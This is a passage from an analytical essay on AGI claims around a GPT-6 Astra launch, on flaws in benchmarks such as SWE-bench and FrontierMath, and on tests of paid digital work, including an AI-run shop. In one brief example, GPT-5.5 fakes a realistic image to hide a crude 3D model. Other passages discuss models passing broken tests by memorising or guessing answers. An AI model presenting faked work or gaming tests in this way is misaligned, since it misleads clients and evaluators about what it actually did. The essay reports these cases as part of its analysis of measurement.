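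Their economic evidence is also limited. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of output from given inputs, by at most 0.66% over ten years. They find such small effects hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan would find them unsurprising even if AGI existed, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Acemoglu's figure is also a forecast that depends on assumptions about what AI can do.

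Someone could accept every experiment cited on both sides and still not know whether AGI has arrived, because the two sides define general intelligence differently. Chen and his colleagues consider a system that does many things well and some things badly to be generally intelligent to a degree, as a person is. Their critics would call it generally intelligent only if it were reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

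### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

This disagreement became much more public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that when they pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did. OpenAI's launch page made no such claim. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes a later post in which Brockman said the era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", which could not settle a forecaster's bet because it fits three different models.

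Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was more definite. On 6 September he wrote "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI, which had trained Astra on Nvidia chips, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. He had already said in March that AGI existed, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang's September post didn't mention this test, and the analyst Gil Luria told Fortune (2026) that such a company remained hypothetical until somebody saw one. TechSpot adds that on a recent earnings call Huang had called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks.

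Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and most of the experts journalists consulted objected to this as much as to the conclusion. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, bets that Astra still fails at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He also says the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney goes further and argues that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim against. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, was more open to the idea and wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

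The consultancy Forrester, however, agreed that AGI had arrived, using a definition it had published earlier. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes a "competent AGI" as one that works within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and notices gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them. This is almost the opposite of the "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's charter. A model could therefore pass Forrester's test and fail OpenAI's even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

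A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the model with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the years, mostly before anyone had a stake in it. Few of these tests had been run directly. In the table below, the entries for the first and third groups draw on the society's evidence, and the count of Marcus–Brundage tasks comes from Marcus.

| Result | Test | Evidence |
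|---|---|---|
| Met, or nearly | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another |
| Not met | Marcus–Brundage tasks | One or two of the ten, where eight would be strong evidence |
| Not tested on Astra itself | Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Not tested on Astra itself | Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the system's designers cannot explain | Results from earlier GPT models |

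The only clear pass is on a test whose makers say that passing it doesn't prove AGI. The evidence from earlier models is probably a fair guide to how Astra would do in a typed conversation, but because it existed before Astra's release, it could not have marked that release as the arrival of AGI. The Lovelace Test may be too easy for any large language model, because nobody can fully explain how such a model produces a given poem. Astra could not take some of the other tests, such as the coffee test, without a robot.

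The society also refused to credit Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra formalised but which came from a more capable internal model. A company's systems may together have most of the abilities on someone's list without any one of them being general.

Even the size of the advance depended on the measure. Goldstuck notes that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks.

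### When a contract depended on the term

A year earlier, Brockman's remarks might have had financial consequences. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board decided when the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could gain if the declaration came late.

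In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and they made less of their agreement depend on one. According to their announcements, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived first. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Only the revenue-sharing agreement still depended on the panel and had no fixed end date.

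The panel settled who would decide whether a system was AGI, but not what criteria they should use. If OpenAI had declared Astra to be AGI, one of the five experts might have followed Chen and voted yes, while another might have asked for Marcus's eight tasks and voted no. Both would have been applying a respectable definition. With billions of dollars at stake, the losing company would have had a strong reason to challenge the choice of experts.

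OpenAI and Microsoft never had to find out, because they replaced the trigger with calendar dates in April 2026. They may have had other commercial reasons, so this is not decisive evidence about the concept. Still, both companies had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition, and they removed the term after trying the $100 billion profit condition and then a panel. Brockman could speak loosely in September partly because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on what he meant.

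### Whether narrower milestones are enough

Dates worked for that contract because both companies mainly needed to know when payments and rights would end. They don't help a government that wants to respond to AI capabilities, or a forecaster trying to predict them. Defenders of a test can fairly say that forecasts, contracts and laws still need a condition someone can check, and that dropping the word "AGI" doesn't provide one.

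Some laws already use a condition that has little to do with general intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A regulator can check this before anyone agrees about what the model can do. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to ability, and a developer who trains more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

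Astra offers a more encouraging example. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach that level, and limited the most dangerous functions to a small group of vetted users. In the same week, the company's president called the model the start of the AGI era, but that claim led to no similar restriction. The narrow milestone guided OpenAI's response because it described a specific danger. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the condition, ran the tests and chose the response.

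Todd would replace the term "AGI" with six abilities. The first three are automating coding, AI research, and scientific research as a whole. The fourth is doing most economically important remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person, and the fifth is doing most economically important work of any kind, including physical work. The sixth is an AI system's ability to automate the making of its own chips, solar panels and software. He thinks each could have large effects of its own, so a forecaster who gives a date for each tells readers far more than one who gives a single date for AGI.

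But a narrower milestone is not always easier to check. Todd's remote-work milestone still contains the word "most", which causes the same problems as it does in OpenAI's charter. For AI research, he suggests asking whether progress would slow down more if a company stopped using its AI or if it fired all its human researchers. This makes clear what automation means, but no company will try both to find out. Forecasters would need an observable substitute, such as a research programme that runs for three months with no human decisions and produces results that outside experts judge as good as a human team's. That test would be expensive and depend on judges, but it would be much easier to agree on than a test of everything a person can do.

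Using several milestones also works only if each one triggers its own requirement. Suppose a law lists five milestones and an AI system meets two. If the law imposes its safety rules "when AI becomes sufficiently general", a court will have to decide whether two out of five is enough, which is the same dispute over whether the system is AGI. The court can avoid that dispute if the law instead requires secure storage of the model after the cybersecurity milestone and outside audits after the research milestone.

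A list of milestones can still miss something. A government that watches for cyberattacks and automated research might overlook a system that is only fairly good at both but is also persuasive and cheap enough to run in millions of copies. Broad tests such as Ng's are useful because they can reveal abilities nobody thought to list. For contracts, laws and most forecasts, though, a short list of separate milestones is better than a single AGI test, provided that each milestone has a named judge and an observable condition.

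## Whether benchmarks keep their meaning once AI systems pass them

An observable condition helps a forecaster only if meeting it still means what the forecaster had in mind. Take the benchmark of 200 faulty programs again, with a threshold of 90% that stands for "can repair software". A model could cross the threshold without that ability in four ways:

- Its training data included the correct repairs, and it remembers them.
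- Its developer trained it on thousands of similar exercises, so it is good at short repairs with a clear bug report and at little else.
- The scoring is faulty and accepts repairs that don't work.
- The programs are a narrow sample, such as small programs in one language, of the software the forecaster cared about.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers released the coding benchmark SWE-bench in 2023. Each problem starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The change must pass tests that the old code failed, plus others that check that nothing else has broken. The model has no access to the tests. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and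 kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the full share may be higher.

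In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the report doesn't mention. One report is a request for a diagram tool to show more information about a program. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for extra features that the report doesn't mention. One report describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the programmers fixed three bugs at once and the tests cover all of them.

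These faults should lower scores, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, a change to the Django software, required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning referred to the setting's introduction in about version 4.1 of Django, which it had evidently learned about from material published after the fix.

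OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized details of each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the report, for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so nobody can correct a model's score for memorization.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to discredit a test on which its rivals looked good. The warning is fair, but OpenAI's own model was among those already exposed to the test, and outsiders can check the examples because the problems and fixes are public.

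If no model could fairly pass the 82 problems the audit found faulty, the highest fair score was 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The median forecast for 2025 was 88%, which was seven points too high but also above that ceiling, so forecasters may have been wrong about the benchmark rather than about AI progress. Epoch AI had doubted that flawed questions were capping the scores, but it assumed that only 5 to 10% were flawed. It also noted that models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. Because that exceeds 83.6%, either models passed some faulty problems by guessing or remembering the answers, or the engineers judged some problems too harshly.

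A threshold of 90% would be even worse, because a model would have to pass at least 32 of the 82 faulty problems to reach it. Doing so would be partly a sign that the model had seen the answers.

### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks cover four programming languages instead of one, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI also found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen the tasks, and no model could recite a complete fix.

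The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

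Some tests were too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified excessive leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain about 69 of these. For the other 36 or more, the model guessed what the tests required, had seen the answer, or faced a task that was fairer than the engineers thought.

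A forecaster who predicted a score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro was therefore right about the number but can't be sure what it shows. The speed of the rise is better evidence, because even if every broken task had changed from a failure to a pass, that would account for only 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 would have to come from sound tasks. But passing a sound test shows only that code works, and a project's maintainers require more than that before they accept it.

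### FrontierMath and the wrong answer key

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem would take a specialist hours, and the hardest, in Tier 4, can take days. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, which software checks against the answer key. Most of the problems are private, which protects them from leaks but also kept outsiders from noticing mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the figure was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, on 12 June the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

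A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so most of these errors probably held scores down. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were unsolvable as scored, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had estimated a ceiling on models' scores from repeated runs on the original problems. Part of this apparent limit on the models came from errors in the test.

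Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a company blog, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. This increase is slightly larger than the correction alone could explain. The old private set had 48 problems, so 35% is about 17 correct answers. If GPT-5.5 also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 problems that remain private, or 71%. Luck or different test settings probably contributed.

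The best FrontierMath Tier 4 score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese AI news site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% (which OpenAI rounds to 98%) and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. These scores come from different editions of the test, but the corrections to the problems can explain less than half of the rise. The best model at launch had solved two or three problems. Even if it were credited with all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored below 40% on the new set. Scores also rose steeply within the old edition, from the 13% that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports for GPT-5 Pro to 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

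Forecasters had to predict the quality of both the answer key and the models. Before the correction, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026. Under the market's rules, it switches to an updated edition if the difficulty is "comparable", so someone has to decide whether an edition with much higher scores qualifies. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* asked about the best scores before September 2026, but Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part without giving a reason.

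Tier 4 is also a narrow sample of mathematics, because every problem has an answer that its author already knows and a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. The AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. Astra settled two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Most mathematicians would score zero, so this result doesn't show that Astra falls short of people. But it does show that Tier 4, on which Astra is nearly perfect, leaves out much of mathematics.

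A smaller test falls between the two. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right. That was in June, the same month Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4.

### What a clean score would stand for

A benchmark with secret problems and perfect scoring might still measure the wrong thing. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make this criticism of tests meant to measure intelligence, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles. They compared models' ARC scores with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, and also looked at practical tasks such as question answering. Models that did better on ARC were often no better elsewhere. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because people may prefer an answer for its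 tone, and a test of learning ability need not predict popularity.

Their more important argument is about two assumptions behind such tests. The first is that a fixed set of tasks will stay representative of what we care about. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot to play handball and badminton and finds that it can't play polo. A forecaster who sets a threshold takes the same risk, because the work that matters in 2035 may not resemble the tasks chosen in 2026. The second assumption is that good scores come from a single underlying trait called intelligence.

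Dhar and colleagues would drop both assumptions and measure generality directly. They define a model's generality as its average score on tasks drawn from a distribution *Q*. But somebody still has to choose *Q*, which is the same problem as deciding what counts as "most economically valuable work". If *Q* gives half its weight to coding, a model that codes well will look general.

They also observe that an average score doesn't show which tasks a model fails. One system might score 80% by failing the hardest fifth of the tasks, and another by failing a scattered fifth that includes trivial ones. Both meet an 80% threshold, but the first is much easier to trust with a job. Current models are closer to the second pattern than people are. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that systems able to solve research-level mathematics can still assert that 9.11 is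 greater than 9.9.

### Why scores rise together

A model's scores on different benchmarks are closely related, which suggests that each benchmark measures more than a skill unique to it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough overlapping results to compare, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

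Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer measured it in AI models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. That average would account for about 20% of the differences if five benchmarks were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. For 19 models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the figure was 90%, compared with a typical 40 to 60% in people.

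Correlated gains across benchmarks count against the strongest version of the critique. A model that had memorised the answers to one benchmark would improve only on that benchmark, so separate leaks can't easily explain the correlation. A forecaster can reasonably treat a large gain on one good test as a sign that gains on others are likely.

But a common factor doesn't show that the models have a single general ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer models are likewise better at almost everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will be correlated across several years of releases. Krakauer adds that models train on overlapping internet text and that developers aim for high scores on the same well-known tests. Either could produce a common factor without much general ability.

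Comparing only models from the same period removes much of the effect of age. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning, it accounted for 64%, and the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Abilities may be becoming less correlated as developers specialise. But with only four models, the factor must account for at least a third of the differences even if the scores are random, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a change.

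The factor also covers only what the five benchmarks test. None of them requires a model to form lasting memories, so a model can score high on the factor even if, like GPT-5, it cannot form any.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra led in mid-September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The combined score is a fair summary of overall progress, but it would mislead anyone who used it to forecast the automation of coding. A forecaster would also have to decide which value of the index counts as AGI, because ranking models doesn't determine it.

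### What the defenders can repair

Supporters of fixed thresholds can respond to these problems by hiding the test items, publishing corrected editions, or relying on an index instead of one score. Each response addresses different failures.

| Reply | Leaked items | Training for the format | Faulty scoring | Narrow sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | Cures it while the items stay secret | No help | No help, and outsiders can't find the errors | No help |
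| Corrected editions | Helps only if new items replace leaked ones | No help | Cures the errors that reviewers find | Helps only if the edition adds new kinds of task |
| Combined indices | Dilutes it | Dilutes it, unless developers train for every test | Dilutes it, unless the errors all point the same way | Helps within the range of the tests included |

FrontierMath allows a direct test of whether access to a benchmark's problems raises scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 old private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42% of those kept back. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results show no sign that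 access helped, although samples this small could hide a modest advantage.

New test items, like secret ones, can keep a model from answering from memory. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a security test from vulnerabilities less than three months old. OpenAI reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that its advantage did not come only from memory. However, someone has to write a new test every few months, and scores from different months may not be comparable.

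Correcting a benchmark works, but one round is rarely enough. SWE-bench Verified was a corrected edition with three expert reviews per problem, yet at least 16% of its problems were still faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a grading error and a faulty problem in January 2026, and FrontierMath needed far more repairs in June. Stronger models now make errors easier to find, so later editions should have fewer of them.

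Averaging benchmarks into an index reduces errors that are independent of each other. If ten benchmarks are each wrong by about ten points in random directions, their average will typically be wrong by about three. Averaging does not reduce a bias they share, such as an overrepresentation of short problems with answers that software can check.

Training models for a benchmark's format is the hardest problem to fix, because developers can do it without leaked answers. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best check is an unfamiliar kind of task, announced too late for anyone to prepare, which is close to what Ng proposes.

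Forecasters can still reduce these problems through their resolution criteria. A question could name the benchmark edition and the harness, since changing the harness alone moved Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. It could also specify what happens if the publisher corrects the test, and require a matching gain on a second benchmark created after the developer trained the model. These conditions would make a leaked answer key or a badly written test much less likely to decide how the question resolves.

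## How AI systems score on paid digital work, and how far the scores can be trusted

A set of software repairs doesn't test whether an AI system can do a whole job, however careful the resolution criteria are. Several teams have tried to get closer to testing that by giving AI systems work that people do for pay. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released one such test, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's.

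### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They excluded 21 that would be hard to test, such as local photography, which is physical work, and search-engine marketing, which can't be judged until the results come in. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of checks and some additions from elsewhere, the team had 240 projects in 23 categories.

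Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product. In one project, the files are a photograph of an engagement ring and a table of its measurements, and the task is to make a 3D model and realistic images of the same ring with a differently cut stone. In another, the only file is a recorded voiceover, and the task is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

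The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Three people independently compare each piece of AI work with the professional's version. They judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The team had tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

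### From six projects to 38

The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows that the best automation rate rose more than sixfold in about eight months. The project counts in this table are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
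| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this score covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the test finished. The leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra or any other model newer than Fable 5.

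Scale Labs gives no margin of error. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate is probably between 12% and 21%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is too large to plausibly be chance, but the early rankings depended on one or two projects.

The score also depends on whether we count projects or money. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but most of those were cheap, so together they were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

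Better harnesses account for some of the rise. Earlier agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists a budget of $50 for the three newest models, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more for the same amount of text. These models also had up to 24 hours per project and could operate more than 30 professional programs with a mouse and keyboard. A second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The center found that this critic improved results but doesn't estimate how much of the rise came from the new setup.

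We can roughly estimate the new harness's effect by comparing two similar models. Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% with an older harness, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.33% with the new one. If the two models were equally good, the harness alone doubled the score. If the harness also doubled Fable 5's score, Fable 5 would have reached about 7.9% without it, and the new harness would explain about 60% of the rise since October 2025. The true share is probably smaller, because Opus 4.8 was presumably the better model. Running an old model in the new harness would give a much better estimate.

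The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 avoids most of this problem because both had the new setup. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. It had three times the budget, but the center set both budgets high enough that most projects would finish within them.

### How much the judges agree

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because judges will nearly always agree when almost every project fails. Two judges who ignored the work and each passed 3% of the projects at random would still agree on 94.2% of them.

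The number of passes is better evidence that the judges were responding to the same qualities in the work. If three judges each passed 3% of projects at random, a majority would pass fewer than one project in 240 on average. In the original test, majorities passed between two and six projects for each agent. The team also audited every piece of AI work that the judges had passed.

Judges found it harder to compare two AI systems' work. They could prefer either version or call it a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but they made opposite choices in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time. The 94.4% figure was measured on the weak agents of 2025, so it doesn't show how reliably people judge Fable 5.

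AI systems cannot yet replace the human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier systems. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and current AI agents are still poor at using such software. Forecasters should therefore not accept an automation rate from an AI judge, even though this one ranked the systems in nearly the right order.

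### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval also compares AI work with a professional's, but AI systems score much higher on it. Patwardhan and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compare the AI's version with a person's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied about 71% of these comparisons. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

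The difference in the mix of tasks probably explains much of this gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their index includes far more design, animation, audio and architecture. Even the weak agents of 2025 had some success with report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

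The index also covers more types of file, and agents often failed to produce usable ones. Judges found corrupted, empty or unusable files in 17.6% of the AI work and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Writing a report offers fewer chances to make this kind of mistake.

The judging rules also differ. A GDPval judge says which of two versions they prefer, so a system equal to the professional should win or tie at least half the time. The index also requires work that a client would accept, and its judges know which version is the reference. Knowing this may make them harsher on the AI, though nobody appears to have measured the effect.

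Projects in the index take people more than twice as long as tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks, but length seems to explain less of the gap than we might expect. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the index don't fall as projects take people longer, and may rise slightly. Models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecaster therefore can't use METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, to predict when AI systems will be able to do most freelance work.

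Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra don't include a GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* covers many companies' models, with web access and a common harness, but it reports Elo ratings, which only compare models with each other. A 400-point lead means judges would prefer the higher-rated model's work about ten times as often as the other's, even if no client would pay for either model's work.

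### What OpenAI reported for Astra

OpenAI did publish Astra's results on two other tests of professional work, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench.

| Model | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not reported | 31.4% |

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark from a Berkeley team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song. According to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*, more than 250 industry experts helped build its 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields and follow the US government's classification of occupations. On the hardest of the three difficulty levels, all the systems in the original test passed an average of 2.6% of tasks.

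Astra's 59.3% is probably an average mark that includes credit for partly finished work, not the share of tasks it completed. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives both measures for earlier models. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks and had an average mark of 40.5%. OpenAI gives Fable 5 a score of 48.7%, which is much closer to the average mark than to the pass rate. If Astra's score is also an average mark, Astra may have fully completed far fewer than half of the tasks.

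The difference matters to anyone who pays for the work. An accountant who completes 60% of a tax return has not saved the client much, because someone else has to find what is missing and finish it. Partly finished work does not count toward the automation rate, which is one reason the rate is so much lower.

Astra leads Sol by about six points on Agents' Last Exam and by much more on AutomationBench, the test of office workflows. Fable 5.1 also scored 14 points higher than Fable 5 on AutomationBench. Gains this large between closely related models suggest rapid progress on office workflows, training aimed at similar tasks, or both. OpenAI reports the best result from any reasoning setting, which may be higher than a customer would get by using one setting throughout.

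### A shop without a task list

In all these tests, the AI system is told what to produce. Supporters of open-ended tests want it to work out what needs doing, as an agent that runs a business must. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces one series of trials of AI-run businesses to the start-up Andon Labs, which put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office around mid-2025.

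In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The company said it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space, in a blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna designed the shop, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

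Luna soon made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It still predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

In September, Huxiu reported that an AI-run shop in San Francisco had lost $62,000 in its first four months. The agent had fallen behind on the rent and approved staff leave without question. Huxiu doesn't name the shop, but the city and opening date fit Andon Market. If it is the same shop, the loss is a discouraging sign for AI systems' chances of passing Suleyman's test, which requires turning the same starting sum, $100,000, into $1 million.

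The loss alone is weak evidence about Luna's ability. Many new shops lose money at first, and Andon Labs had signed the lease before Luna took over, so a human manager might have lost as much. The missed rent and careless approval of leave are stronger evidence, because a competent manager should avoid both even in a bad month. A fair comparison would need several shops with human managers and several with AI managers, all starting with the same amount of money. Five of each would require $1 million in starting money alone.

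In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, co-founder Axel Backlund says Andon Labs instead aims to understand how AI models behave in situations he expects to become common. A record of bad decisions serves that purpose well, but it doesn't give a forecaster a score or a pass mark.

### Cost, taste and the choice of projects

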